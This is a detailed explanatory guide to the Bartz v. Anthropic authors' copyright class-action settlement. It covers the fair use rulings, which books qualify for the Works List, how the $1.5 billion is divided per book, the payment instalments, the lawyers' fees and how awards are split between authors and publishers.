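# The Anthropic authors settlement: what it pays and which claims it releases

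## What was the lawsuit about, and why did it settle?

*Bartz v. Anthropic* is a U.S. copyright lawsuit over books that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude AI models, downloaded from online pirate libraries. Three authors filed it in August 2024. It became a class action, in which a few named plaintiffs represent everyone in a defined group and the result binds every member who does not opt out. The two sides settled in late summer 2025, about three months before trial, and a federal court in California gave final approval on July 20, 2026. Anthropic pays $1.5 billion plus interest for 482,460 listed books, and the owners of those books give up certain claims over the company's past conduct.

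### What Anthropic did

The three authors were Andrea Bartz, a thriller novelist, and Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, who write non-fiction. Two companies through which Bartz and Johnson market their work joined the suit later. The authors complained that Anthropic had taken their books without paying for even one copy, and that it had then copied them again to train large language models, the systems that generate Claude's text.

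Judge William Alsup, who handled the case until he retired, set out the facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025). In early 2021, Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. That June, he downloaded at least five million files from Library Genesis, or LibGen. In July 2022, Anthropic downloaded at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror, or PiLiMi. According to the court's *Order on Class Certification* (2025), its engineers first compared the two libraries and downloaded only what LibGen lacked. The downloads total more than seven million files, but the number of distinct, registered books among them is far smaller.

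By 2024 Anthropic had changed how it acquired books. It hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, and spent many millions of dollars on print books, often second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Anthropic added the scans to the pirated files in a central library that it meant to keep forever. Its engineers picked different subsets of the library to train particular models. The company kept the pirated files even after it had grown wary, for legal reasons, of training on them.

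News reports, such as ABC News's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), tend to describe the case as being about pirated books used to train Claude, but the court papers are more specific. According to the evidence before Alsup, Anthropic had trained various models on portions of all three pirate collections. The court's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) quotes Anthropic's representation in the settlement that no part of LibGen or PiLiMi was in the training data of any model it released commercially. Both statements can be true, since a company trains many models that it never releases. But no trial tested Anthropic's representation, and it doesn't cover Books3.

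### The fair use ruling of June 2025

Anthropic's main defence was fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Before any class existed, the company asked for summary judgment on that defence, which is a ruling without a trial when the undisputed facts settle the matter. The Copyright Act requires courts deciding fair use to weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the work's market.

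Much depended on how many uses Anthropic had made of the books. Anthropic argued that it had made only one, since every copy from the first download onwards was for training models. The authors argued that it had made at least two, first building a library and then training on parts of it. Alsup agreed with the authors on this point and ruled on each use separately on June 23, 2025.

| Factor | Copies used for training | Scans of purchased books | Pirated library copies |
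|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character | Favors fair use | Favors fair use | Against |
| Nature of the work | Against | Slightly against | Against |
| Amount copied | Favors fair use | Favors fair use | Against |
| Market effect | Favors fair use | Neutral | Against |
| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use on this record; trial ordered |

Alsup found the use of the books for training "quintessentially transformative", meaning that it put them to a new purpose and did not substitute for them. He assumed in the authors' favor that the models had memorized the books almost verbatim, but this did not change his answer because the authors did not allege that any infringing text had reached a Claude user. He added that they could bring a different case if outputs did infringe. The authors also argued that Claude would flood the market with competing books. Alsup replied that this was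 like complaining about teaching schoolchildren to write well. He accepted that a market for licensing books for training could develop, but held that copyright law does not reserve that market for authors. This part of the ruling formally covers only the named plaintiffs' books.

Alsup also found that scanning the print books was fair use, but on a narrower ground. Anthropic had bought each copy and was entitled to keep it. It destroyed the paper copy, replaced it with a single digital file and, on the evidence, did not share that file outside the company. Alsup treated this as a change of format that saved space and made the text searchable. He did not accept Anthropic's broader argument that the scanning was fair use because the training was.

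Anthropic lost on the pirated library. Its lawyers argued that the downloads were a necessary step towards a lawful end. Alsup disagreed because the company never used some of the files for training and kept all of them, including those it had decided never to train on. He treated the general-purpose library as a use in its own right, one that replaced copies Anthropic could have bought. He also doubted that anyone could justify pirating a book that was on sale, even to use the copy once for a fair purpose and then delete it, but he said he did not need to decide the case on that rule. The holding therefore depends on Anthropic having kept the books as well as pirated them. Alsup wrote that buying a copy later would not cancel the liability, though it might reduce the damages.

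Only Anthropic had asked for summary judgment, so Alsup had to read the disputed evidence in the authors' favor, and denying the request meant that a trial would decide whether the downloading was fair use. His wording shifted over the following months. In July he wrote that Anthropic "is liable for all pirated copies", but in August, in the court's *Order Denying Motion to Stay* (2025), he wrote that the company would have every opportunity to prove fair use to a jury. The safest reading is his October wording, in the court's *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2025), that the downloading was not fair use "at least not on the summary judgment record".

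The ruling also came from a single trial court, so it doesn't bind other courts, and the case settled before any appeals court could review it. At least one other judge has ruled differently on similar facts. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, which also involved downloads from LibGen, the court treated the downloaded copies as an integral part of training and found fair use, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*.

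### Class certification and the sums at stake

The lawsuit involved only three authors and a handful of titles until July 17, 2025, when Alsup certified a class. This allowed the plaintiffs to sue on behalf of everyone who owned the right to reproduce a qualifying book in the LibGen or PiLiMi downloads. The class included legal owners, often publishers, and beneficial owners, typically authors who gave up the right in return for royalties. Alsup refused to certify a class for Books3, because the file names were too poor to identify the books reliably, or one for the scanned books, because his fair use ruling had left little to recover. He named Graeber and the other two authors' companies, Andrea Bartz, Inc. and MJ + KJ Inc., to represent the class, with the law firms Lieff Cabraser and Susman Godfrey as class counsel.

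Certification mattered so much because of statutory damages, which a copyright owner can claim for each infringed work without proving a loss. The ordinary range is $750 to $30,000 per work. The minimum drops to $200 if the infringer reasonably believed the use was fair, and the maximum rises to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Each work counts once, however many times the defendant copied it. For the 482,460 books on the final list, the total could have been from about $96 million to about $72 billion. In the summer of 2025, before that list existed, Anthropic argued against certification and multiplied the maximum by five million books, which comes to $750 billion. Alsup replied that under the precedents of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court above him, the size of a defendant's possible liability is no reason to refuse a class.

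Anthropic tried to reach that appeals court before the trial, which Alsup had set for December 1. It asked him to let it appeal the fair use loss immediately. It also petitioned the Ninth Circuit under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 23(f), which allows an early appeal of class certification if the appeals court agrees to hear it. The company argued that the certification was rushed and put "inordinate pressure on Anthropic to settle notwithstanding the merits", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Seeks Appeal of Authors' Class in AI Training Dispute* (2025). On August 11 Alsup declined to pause the case in the meantime. Two days later Anthropic filed an emergency request asking the Ninth Circuit to pause it, warning that its reputation would be harmed once notices went out to as many as seven million people, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Anthropic Files Emergency Appeal to Delay AI Copyright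 Trial* (2025). The petition was fully briefed but the Ninth Circuit had not ruled on it when the parties signed a term sheet on August 25.

### Why both sides settled

Anthropic's court filings are the best evidence of its reasons for settling, though a company asking for an appeal has a motive to describe its position as desperate. Anthropic told Alsup that a large verdict could require an appeal bond (security that a losing defendant posts while it appeals) big enough to destroy the company. Authors Alliance (2025), an authors' group that filed a brief supporting the petition, argued that a defendant facing tens of billions of dollars in damages will probably settle whatever the merits, and that the courts will then never answer the legal questions about AI that matter to millions of other authors. Alsup was not persuaded by Anthropic's prediction of ruin. He wrote that it piled "assumption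 upon assumption", since a jury might still clear Anthropic completely, and that if the company lost big, it would be "because what it did wrong was also big".

Alsup was right that it would take a long run of defeats to ruin Anthropic, but settling could make sense for the company even without one. The $1.5 billion is about $3,100 a book before costs, and a jury could have awarded nearly ten times that without finding that the company acted wilfully. There was also evidence of wilfulness. Alsup had found that Mann knew the LibGen files were pirated, and had quoted the chief executive, Dario Amodei, on avoiding the "legal/practice/business slog" of acquiring books lawfully. Anthropic also gave up nothing on training by settling, because it had already won on that issue. Authors Alliance was right about one consequence, since the fair use questions in this case never reached the Ninth Circuit.

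Alsup thought the plaintiffs had a strong case on the downloading, but they could still have come away with nothing. At trial they would have had to prove every fact that he had so far assumed in their favor. Anthropic might have persuaded the jury that it used the files only for training. It might also have shown that it honestly believed the copying was fair, which could have reduced the award to $200 a work. The Ninth Circuit might have decertified the class, or disputes over who owned which rights might have broken it up later. Even a large verdict would have been at risk. Araceli Martínez-Olguín, the judge who took over the case, noted in the final approval order that courts have questioned whether multi-billion-dollar statutory awards to large classes are compatible with due process. Some class members disagreed with their lawyers about whether roughly $3,000 a book was a fair settlement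 given these risks.

### How the court approved the settlement

A class settlement resolves the legal claims of people who never hired the lawyers and may not know the case exists. The parties therefore can't settle privately, as they could in an ordinary lawsuit. Rule 23(e) of the federal rules requires a judge to approve the settlement, in two steps.

At the first step, preliminary approval, the judge decides whether the court "will likely be able to" approve the deal and certify the class for a final judgment. If so, the judge orders notice to the class. Alsup held hearings on the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) on September 8 and 25, and his questions led the lawyers to rewrite parts of the notice. He gave preliminary approval from the bench at the second hearing and issued his written reasons on October 17, so some references give the later date.

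Class members then had time to file a claim, opt out or object. The settlement administrator sent direct notice to 594,945 potential members. At the second step, the judge holds a hearing and decides whether the settlement is "fair, reasonable, and adequate", based on factors such as the strength of the plaintiffs' case, the risk of losing class status, the evidence gathered and the reaction of the class. Martínez-Olguín held that hearing on May 14, 2026. She reviewed 54 objections and comments, overruled all the objections, and granted final approval on July 20. The same order dismissed the case with prejudice, so the plaintiffs cannot bring it again.

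| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 19, 2024 | Bartz, Graeber and Johnson sue Anthropic |
| June 23, 2025 | Alsup rules on fair use |
| July 17, 2025 | Alsup certifies the LibGen and PiLiMi class |
| August 25, 2025 | The parties sign a term sheet |
| September 5, 2025 | The parties sign the settlement agreement |
| September 25, 2025 | Alsup grants preliminary approval |
| May 14, 2026 | Martínez-Olguín holds the final approval hearing |
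| July 20, 2026 | Martínez-Olguín grants final approval |

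## Which books are covered, and why so few of the millions downloaded?

The settlement covers the 482,460 books on the Works List, which class counsel compiled. That is about 7 percent of the roughly seven million files Anthropic downloaded from LibGen and PiLiMi. Most of the other files were duplicates or books that nobody had registered with the US Copyright Office in time.

Counsel built the list from the class definition, which Alsup wrote when he certified the class in July 2025. Neither side had asked for that exact wording, according to Wolters Kluwer. To meet the definition, a book must:

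- be in the version of LibGen or PiLiMi that Anthropic downloaded;
- have an International Standard Book Number (ISBN) or an Amazon Standard Identification Number (ASIN);
- have a US copyright registration dating from within five years of its first publication; and
- have a registration that predates Anthropic's download, or that came within three months of first publication.

The class consists of the legal and beneficial owners of the exclusive right to reproduce such a book. A company that owns only the film rights is not a member. Alsup also left out Anthropic's directors, officers and employees, and the personnel of federal agencies and the district court.

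### The reason for each test

The settlement covers only books that Anthropic downloaded, because an owner could not sue over a copy that Anthropic never took. This limit has confused authors who found their books in *The Atlantic*'s database of LibGen titles. The magazine compiled its database in March 2025, as the Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement FAQ* explains, but Anthropic took nothing from LibGen after July 2021. A book that reached LibGen between those dates is covered only if Anthropic got it from PiLiMi.

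The ISBN or ASIN test exists to identify the books. Anthropic had argued that nobody could be sure what the millions of files contained. But its co-founder had downloaded LibGen's catalog, which listed each book's title, author, publisher and ISBN. The catalog also gave a hash for each file, a short code computed from its contents, which an expert could recompute to check that Anthropic's file was the one described. Anthropic's expert reviewed 13,733 complaints that LibGen's users had collected over several years, but that was only about one for every 400 books. Alsup explained in the court's *Order on Class Certification* that a title and author alone were not enough, because they can fit several editions of a classic, each with its own copyright. An ISBN usually belongs to a single edition, and counsel could use it to find the matching copyright registration.

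The five-year test makes the copyrights easier to prove. An author owns the copyright in a book without registering it. But if the book was registered within five years of first publication, section 410(c) of the Copyright Act requires the court to presume that the copyright is valid and that the facts on the certificate are true, including the author, the original claimant and the publication date. Anthropic could still have tried to disprove those facts, but the plaintiffs did not have to start by proving them for each of several hundred thousand books.

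With the last test, Alsup limited the class to owners who could claim statutory damages. Section 412 generally allows those damages only if the owner registered the work before the infringement began or within three months of first publication. Other owners have to prove their actual losses. Alsup noted that excluding them also avoided a conflict of interest between members who could claim statutory damages and members who could not.

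Alsup's definition did not give a date for the download, which led to some conflicting advice. Because Anthropic had downloaded LibGen about a year before PiLiMi, the Association of American Publishers told its readers that the cutoff for some works was June 2021, and the Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Post Webinar QA* (2025) also gave 2021. The parties had already chosen a single date, August 10, 2022, in the *Class Action Settlement Agreement*. This helps some owners, because a book that Anthropic took from LibGen in June 2021 can qualify even if its owner registered it in early 2022.

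### From seven million files to 482,460 works

The best figures are in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement*, the long explanation the settlement administrator sent to potential class members. All figures in this table except the last are approximate.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Files downloaded from LibGen and PiLiMi | 7 million |
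| Duplicate files | 3 million |
| Unique works | 4 million |
| Unique works in languages other than English | 2.5 million |
| Unique works in English | 1.5 million |
| Works on the final Works List | 482,460 |

Duplicates were common despite Anthropic's effort to avoid them. Kirk Wallace Johnson's *The Feather Thief*, for example, appeared once in the LibGen files and twice in the PiLiMi files, and those three copies count as one work.

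Removing the duplicates left about four million works, but some 3.5 million of those did not make the list. The notice attributes much of the drop to registration, though it does not give separate totals for books without an ISBN or ASIN, books without a registration and books registered too late. Most of the 2.5 million non-English works were unregistered, as were many of the English ones, and many registered works failed the date tests. Counsel also removed files that were empty, corrupted or incomplete. About two-thirds of the English works were excluded, or more if the list includes works in other languages.

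Alsup had made certification conditional on counsel producing a list of works, so counsel were already compiling one when the case settled. Anthropic gave them the downloaded files and the catalogs. Counsel and their experts extracted ISBNs from the text of the files and also used descriptions written by LibGen and PiLiMi users. They compared this information with Copyright Office records and industry ISBN databases, and checked many books by hand. On September 1, 2025, they sent a draft to Anthropic, which had two weeks to propose changes.

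Counsel Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser argue in their *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026) that few qualifying books are missing. The $1.5 billion covered up to 500,000 works, so Anthropic could have added about 17,500 more books at no extra cost. Each would have protected it from another possible claim, but it added none. This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic knew of no large group of missing books. It is weaker evidence about books with poor catalog entries, which Anthropic might also have struggled to identify.

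### Why the Works List is decisive

A book that isn't on the Works List is outside the settlement even if it passes every test, and its owners keep their claims. Under the original definition, if such a book had been left off the list by mistake, its owners might have received no notice, and a later court would have had to decide whether they had given up their claims. Alsup addressed this at preliminary approval by adding a sentence to the definition: "only works included on the Works List are in the Class." The settlement agreement already had a similar sentence about the owners of listed works.

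At Alsup's suggestion, the parties also stipulated, for the settlement only, that every listed work meets all the requirements that concern the work itself, including the dates of publication, registration and download. Claimants therefore don't have to produce evidence that Anthropic downloaded the book or that it was registered on time. Alsup explained in the court's preliminary approval opinion that class members need to prove only that they own the relevant rights.

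The list contains errors because counsel combined data from several sources. Some entries, for example, name an audiobook narrator as an author, and the Authors Guild told its members that such a narrator has no right to a share. A more serious error is an entry whose ISBN belongs to one book and whose registration number belongs to another. Counsel says the registration number decides which book is covered, because it is the only detail that appears exactly once for each of the 482,460 works. Martínez-Olguín cited counsel's explanation of this numbering when she rejected an objection that the list was unclear. Owners who find a confusing entry should therefore check its registration number first.

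### Three examples

Andrea Bartz's novel *The Herd* was published and registered for copyright in 2020. Anthropic downloaded it from both LibGen and PiLiMi. The novel has an ISBN and easily passes both registration tests. Bartz's company granted the publisher an exclusive license in return for royalties, so the company and the publisher share a single claim for the book, even though Anthropic took it from two libraries.

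Suppose another novelist published a thriller through Amazon in 2019 and never registered it, and Anthropic downloaded it from LibGen. The thriller has an ASIN, so it passes the identification test, but it fails both registration tests. The novelist still owns the copyright but gets no payment from the settlement and gives up no claims over that book. Alsup noted in the certification order that some self-published authors might have an ASIN but choose not to register.

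Suppose a publisher brought out a history book in March 2020 but did not register it until November 2022. The registration came within five years of publication, but after August 10, 2022 and long after the three-month period had ended. The book does not qualify, even if the author's contract required the publisher to register it promptly. It would have qualified if the publisher had registered it in January 2022. A book published in 2010 and registered in 2018 does not qualify either, because it was registered more than five years after publication, even though the registration predates the download.

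### Objections from owners who were left out

Counsel's motion lists seventeen submissions from people and companies who wanted the class to include books without a qualifying registration. Eight came from Italian publishing houses, including Garzanti and Longanesi. Some objectors argued the registration rule would exclude small publishers and independent authors, who often do not register their books. Others said it was unfair to foreign authors, whose work may be protected without registration, and to authors whose publishers had failed to meet their obligation to register books. Two objectors criticized the ISBN requirement because it excludes journal articles.

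Natasha Grace, an author, objected that the list omitted works of hers that were part of a group registration, which covers several works under one number. Every entry on the list has a different registration number, so books that share a number could not each have their own entry.

Martínez-Olguín overruled these objections in her final approval order. She held that people outside the class have no standing, or legal right, to object to the settlement, and reasoned that it does not harm them because they keep all their claims over unlisted books. She adopted Alsup's reasoning that the registration and ISBN requirements let the class rely on registrations as evidence and seek statutory damages. She did not decide whether Grace's group registration would otherwise have met the tests.

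The court's answer is legally convincing, but keeping a claim is worth much less than being paid. Alsup had written that without a class action "there will likely be no action at all", because few owners could afford to sue Anthropic alone. Suing alone is especially impractical for owners who registered late or never registered, since they generally cannot claim statutory damages. But including them would have been risky for everyone else. The class would have had to prove many owners' losses individually, and Anthropic would have had a stronger argument against allowing a class action.

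## How does $1.5 billion become a payment per book?

Each claimed book should bring its owners about $3,127 before interest. The court deducts lawyers' fees and costs from the $1.5 billion, and the settlement administrator, JND Legal Administration, divides the rest equally among the claimed books. A bestseller gets the same share as an academic monograph, no matter how many co-owners split it. Owners get the money in stages because Anthropic is paying in instalments. The first payment, $2,203.56 a book, went out in late November 2026.

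### The calculation

The deductions come from the court's final approval order.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Settlement Fund, before interest | $1,500,000,000 |
| Class counsel's fees | −$101,561,111 |
| Class counsel's past expenses | −$2,635,197 |
| Reserve for future costs | −$18,220,000 |
| Service awards to the three class representatives | −$45,000 |
| Left for owners | $1,377,538,692 |
| Share if owners had claimed all 482,460 listed books | $2,855 |
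| Share for each of the 440,490 books claimed by April 16, 2026 | $3,127 |

Before any deductions, $1.5 billion spread over the whole Works List is about $3,109 a book. Legal fees and running costs take about $122.5 million, or $254 a book, leaving $2,855. But nobody had claimed 41,970 of the listed books by the April count. Their shares go to the owners of the other books, adding about $272 a book and raising the share to about $3,127, slightly more than before deductions. The novelist Courtney Milan reached the same result in a calculation reproduced in *Anthropic Settlement Update*, a post on Writer Beware, a watchdog blog for authors.

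The figure of $3,000 a book, which Alsup and most news reports used, comes from dividing $1.5 billion by 500,000, the approximate number of books the parties expected to be on the list when they negotiated. Under the settlement agreement, Anthropic would have had to pay another $3,000 for every book it added beyond that number. Without this clause, the company could have added many more books and gained a release for each without increasing the fund, which would have left less money for the owners of the books already listed. The clause never applied because the final list fell short of 500,000. The agreement didn't reduce the fund for a shorter list, so more money was available for each listed book.

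### Why owners claimed so many of the books

The 440,490 claimed books are 91.3 percent of the list. Participation in class actions is usually very low, averaging below 10 percent by some estimates that Writer Beware cites. An objector named Story had told the court that the claims rate did not bode well for full participation. Martínez-Olguín overruled the objection, citing the 91.3 percent rate and a New York case in which the court had called an 86 percent rate "magnitudes above the average".

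The 91 percent rate is the share of books claimed, not the share of authors who filed. A valid claim from one owner is enough for a book to count, and publishers could claim for thousands of titles at once. Bloomsbury alone had 14,087 titles on the list, almost 3 percent of the total. The administrator also had unusually good contact details. For 99.5 percent of the listed books, it sent potential owners notices that did not bounce.

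### What can still change the figure

The payment per book depends most on the number of accepted claims. The Authors Guild told its members in October 2025 that the final amount would be the fund divided by the number of claimed works, and that number was still changing after April. The administrator can reject fraudulent or incomplete claims, and at the current level every 1,000 books that drop out add about $7 to each remaining share. Claims processed late reduce each share. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the first round of payments covered nearly 450,000 books. If 450,000 is the final total, the share before interest falls from $3,127 to about $3,061. Faisal describes all of those books as undisputed. If that is correct, adding the disputed books would raise the total and lower the share further. But the description may be a mistake, since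 it would mean that almost none of the claims were in dispute.

Interest adds to the $1.5 billion. The administrator holds Anthropic's deposits in an escrow account and may invest them only in bank deposits, Treasury bills and other instruments backed by the US government. Anthropic also owes interest on the two later instalments of $450 million each, at the three-month Treasury bill rate, from the date of preliminary approval until it pays. The fund pays the tax on its earnings.

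The $18.22 million reserve equals about $41 per claimed book, but owners will probably receive little of it. It has to cover the administrator, whose expenses the court put at about $15 million, and the special master, a neutral lawyer who settles disputes between co-owners. Class counsel need the court's permission to spend any of the reserve. To get it, they must give a detailed breakdown of the costs, explain why they incurred them, and attest that the amounts are reasonable, with comparisons from other cases. Any unspent money stays in the fund for owners.

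### What happens to unclaimed money

Anthropic pays the full $1.5 billion no matter how many books owners claim. In some class settlements, the defendant keeps whatever the class doesn't claim, so it benefits from fewer claims. This agreement allows a refund only if one of the parties terminates the whole settlement, which they could do if, for example, an appeals court reversed the judgment.

If nobody files a valid claim for a book, the administrator leaves that book out of the division, as in the calculation above. If an owner files a claim but never collects the payment, the money returns to the fund. Checks expire 90 days after the administrator issues them. When an electronic payment fails, the administrator must try to contact the owner within 30 days, and the owner loses the money if the payment still hasn't gone through after 90 days. The administrator then divides the returned money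 among the owners who did collect, in proportion to what they have already received.

Further rounds of payment can follow until sending out the money would cost more than the amount left. If postage would cost too much, the administrator may pay only owners who can take electronic transfers. Any final remainder goes to an outside recipient such as a charity, which lawyers call *cy pres*. The plaintiffs would propose the recipient, and Anthropic and the court would have to agree. The parties wrote that they intended to avoid this and pay everything to class members. With nearly half a million claimed books, even a remainder of a few million dollars would come to only several dollars a book.

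### The four instalments

Anthropic agreed to pay $300 million soon after preliminary approval, $300 million soon after final approval, and $450 million by each of two later deadlines. A large share sale or a stock market listing would make those last two payments due sooner.

| Instalment | Latest date under the basic schedule | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| $300 million | October 2, 2025 | Fell due after preliminary approval |
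| $300 million | July 27, 2026 | Fell due after final approval |
| $450 million | September 25, 2026 | Anthropic paid on August 19, 2026 |
| $450 million | September 25, 2027 | Listing moved the deadline to December 20, 2026 |

The first three instalments total $1.05 billion, or 70 percent of the $1.5 billion. The Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website, which JND runs, therefore describes the first payment to owners as about 70 percent of the award for each book, with the rest to follow after Anthropic's last deposit. *Bartz v Anthropic when to expect payments next steps* (2026), an update from the Textbook & Academic Authors Association (TAA), reports that class counsel had announced the same split over the summer. At that time, the last deposit still looked likely to arrive in September 2027.

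Two kinds of event bring a $450 million instalment forward. One is a "Qualified Financing", in which Anthropic raises at least $5 billion by selling preferred stock, the type of share that private investors in start-ups usually buy. The agreement excludes the company's Series F round. The other event is a "Liquidity Event", which is either a liquidation transaction, as defined in Anthropic's charter, or an initial public offering (IPO) of common stock that raises at least $10 billion for Anthropic before costs. Anthropic must pay within 30 days of either event.

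Anthropic raised more than $5 billion in each of two funding rounds in the first half of 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026) reported the completion of one round on February 12. Fiegerman's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion* (2026) describes the other, a $65 billion Series H in late May, just before the company filed confidentially for an IPO. Neither round triggered an immediate payment to the fund, because the 30 days ran from the closing of the round or from final approval, whichever came later. Final approval came on July 20, so the instalment was due on August 19. According to Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, which cites a status report by class counsel, Anthropic paid that day. The financing clause therefore brought the money in only 37 days before the ordinary deadline.

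The IPO made a much bigger difference. Under the agreement, only events after Anthropic has paid the previous instalment can bring forward the last $450 million, so the February and May rounds could not bring it forward too. The listing came three months after the August payment. Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering closed on November 20 and that the company received about $91.6 billion before costs, more than nine times the $10 billion threshold. Some existing shareholders also sold stock in the offering, but their proceeds do not count towards the threshold. Anthropic raised about $26 billion more that day by selling common stock privately to Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and other companies, but that sale alone would not have triggered the clause because it was neither a public offering nor a sale of preferred stock.

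Thirty days from the closing is December 20, 2026, about nine months before the original deadline. *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (Entangled Text, 2026) also concluded that the listing had triggered the clause. Its figure for the IPO is smaller because it leaves out the extra shares that the banks running the sale had an option to buy.

Owners give up a little interest in exchange for earlier payment. At an assumed 4 percent a year, nine months' interest on $450 million would be about $13.5 million, or roughly $30 per claimed book. Most owners would probably accept that to get about $900 sooner. They also no longer bear the risk that Anthropic will run into financial trouble before September 2027.

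Anthropic has a 30-day grace period for late payments. After that, it owes interest on the overdue amount at the Treasury bill rate plus 9 percent a year, compounded weekly. Once a payment is 90 days late, everything the company still owes is due immediately. Anthropic must still pay into the fund on time if someone appeals the final approval.

If the first payment of $2,203.56 is exactly 70 percent of the award, the full award is about $3,148. Faisal and others still give about $3,000, which looks too low. The first payment is also more than Anthropic's first three deposits alone would cover. Those deposits total $1.05 billion, which leaves about $2,175 a book for 440,490 books, or about $2,129 for 450,000, after subtracting the whole reserve, the expenses and 70 percent of the lawyers' fees. Interest probably accounts for much of the difference. The last deposit, minus the remaining 30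 percent of the fees, should add between $930 and $955 a book, plus interest.

### The lawyers' fees

Class counsel took the case without charging the class, and their fee comes out of the Settlement Fund. Anthropic pays the same total whatever the fee, so a larger fee leaves less for the owners. Under the agreement, counsel could request up to 25 percent of the fund, and Anthropic could oppose the request. Counsel first asked for 20 percent and later lowered the request to 12.5 percent. Judge Martínez-Olguín awarded just under 6.8 percent.

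| Fee | Amount | Multiple of the lawyers' time | Cost per claimed book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap in the agreement | $375 million | 13.8 | $851 |
| First request | $300 million | 11.1 | $681 |
| Revised request | $187.5 million | 6.92 | $426 |
| Award | $101.6 million | 3.75 | $231 |

US courts generally set such fees in one of two ways. They can award a percentage of the fund, usually starting at 25 percent in the Ninth Circuit, or they can multiply the hours the lawyers reasonably worked by their hourly rates to get a figure called the lodestar. A court can then apply a multiplier to the lodestar to reflect the quality of the work, the result, the difficulty of the case and the risk that the lawyers would earn nothing. The Ninth Circuit has warned that the 25 percent benchmark may be of little help for very large funds, because it can give the lawyers a windfall.

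Martínez-Olguín chose the lodestar for that reason. Counsel reported 22,491 hours of work through December 1, 2025, and expected to work another 11,891 by the end of February 2027. Their rates ranged from $550 to $2,250 an hour. She accepted the hours and the rates, which produced a lodestar of $27,082,963. The revised request would have paid counsel 6.92 times that amount, compared with multipliers of 1.99 in a $725 million privacy settlement with Facebook and 2.5 in a $415 million settlement for technology workers. She chose a multiplier of 3.75, near the top of the range of 1 to 4 that is common in the Ninth Circuit. The award comes to about $2,950 an hour, including hours that counsel had not yet worked.

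There is a reasonable case for paying the lawyers more. They secured the largest copyright class settlement in history within about a year of filing suit, and a fee based on hours can reward lawyers who drag a case out. The judge answered that a multiplier already rewards a quick settlement, and that an excessive fee is still a windfall even if the work was efficient. She also discussed a recent settlement for college athletes, in which the court awarded the lawyers 20 percent of a $1.976 billion fund. That is about three times the percentage she allowed here, but according to class counsel the multiplier in that case was only 3.3 or 3.4, so the lawyers in *Bartz* earned slightly more relative to the hours they worked.

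Eight people filed objections to the fee request. The judge overruled the objections in light of the reduced award, adding that they did not properly account for the risk counsel had taken. The objectors still got a good part of what they wanted, since the cut from $187.5 million to $101.6 million left about $85.9 million more in the fund, or about $195 per claimed book. Compared with the first request, owners are about $450 a book better off.

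She made two other cuts, which together saved only about $1 a book. She refused to reimburse $340,000 that lawyers outside the appointed firms had contributed to the costs of the case, and she reduced the service awards from $50,000 to $15,000 for each class representative. She also awarded no fees to lawyers whom the court had not appointed, and some of them have appealed that decision.

Class counsel will receive their fee in stages. The agreement tied their payments to Anthropic's deposits, but at Alsup's first hearing on the settlement they committed to collecting the fee only as class members were paid. The court is also withholding 10 percent of the fee, about $10.2 million, until the parties file a full account of the payments. Roughly a third of the hours behind the award were projections, so counsel must then report whether they worked them. If they recorded fewer hours than projected,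 the judge can keep some or all of the withheld money in the fund, which would be worth up to $23 per claimed book.

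## How is each payment divided between author and publisher?

For most trade books, the author and the publisher each get half of the award unless one of them claims a different share. Authors whose rights have reverted to them get the whole award. Textbooks have no standard split, so their rightsholders have to rely on the contract. These rules come from class counsel's *Plan of Allocation and Distribution* (2025), which the court approved along with the settlement.

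The examples below assume an award of $3,127 a book. Class Counsel's *Status Report* (2026) gives the final number of claimed books as 449,731. This is slightly more than the count used to calculate the $3,127, but interest should make up the difference.

### Why both can claim

The class includes both legal and beneficial owners, so a publisher and an author can each claim for the same book. According to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, an author who has assigned the entire copyright remains a beneficial owner as long as the publisher still owes royalties. Penguin Random House's *Bartz v. Anthropic Copyright Settlement FAQ for Authors* (2026) states that the two claims "do not cancel each other out".

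A contributor with no right to royalties is not a beneficial owner. The Authors Guild gives the example of a translator who took a single lump sum and therefore gets no share. A publisher that commissioned a book as a work for hire owns all of it and can claim the full award.

Alsup reasoned in the preliminary approval opinion that the award should be the same for every book because Anthropic had pirated them all in the same way. He considered the division between co-owners "largely collateral to this case" because it depends on private contracts that did not involve Anthropic. He noted that all the class representatives were authors or their companies, and wrote that the absence of a publisher might be a problem. If so, he expected it to surface during the claims and objections.

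### The rules for sharing an award

The even split is called the Default Option. If the author and the publisher both choose it, neither has to produce the contract. Bloomberg Law's *Authors Detail Plan to Split Share of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Deal* (2025) reported that class counsel made the even split optional because they could not review every contract. Either owner can tick a box on the claim form to ask for a different share, but must then send in the contract or other evidence. Co-authors divide the authors' half equally unless they specify otherwise, and co-publishers do the same with the publishers' half.

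Hachette told authors in its *Anthropic Settlement Claims Process FAQs* that it intended to accept the default split in most cases. Amazon Publishing made no claim and assigned its share to its authors, according to Writer Beware's *Deadline Approaching to File a Claim in the Anthropic Settlement*.

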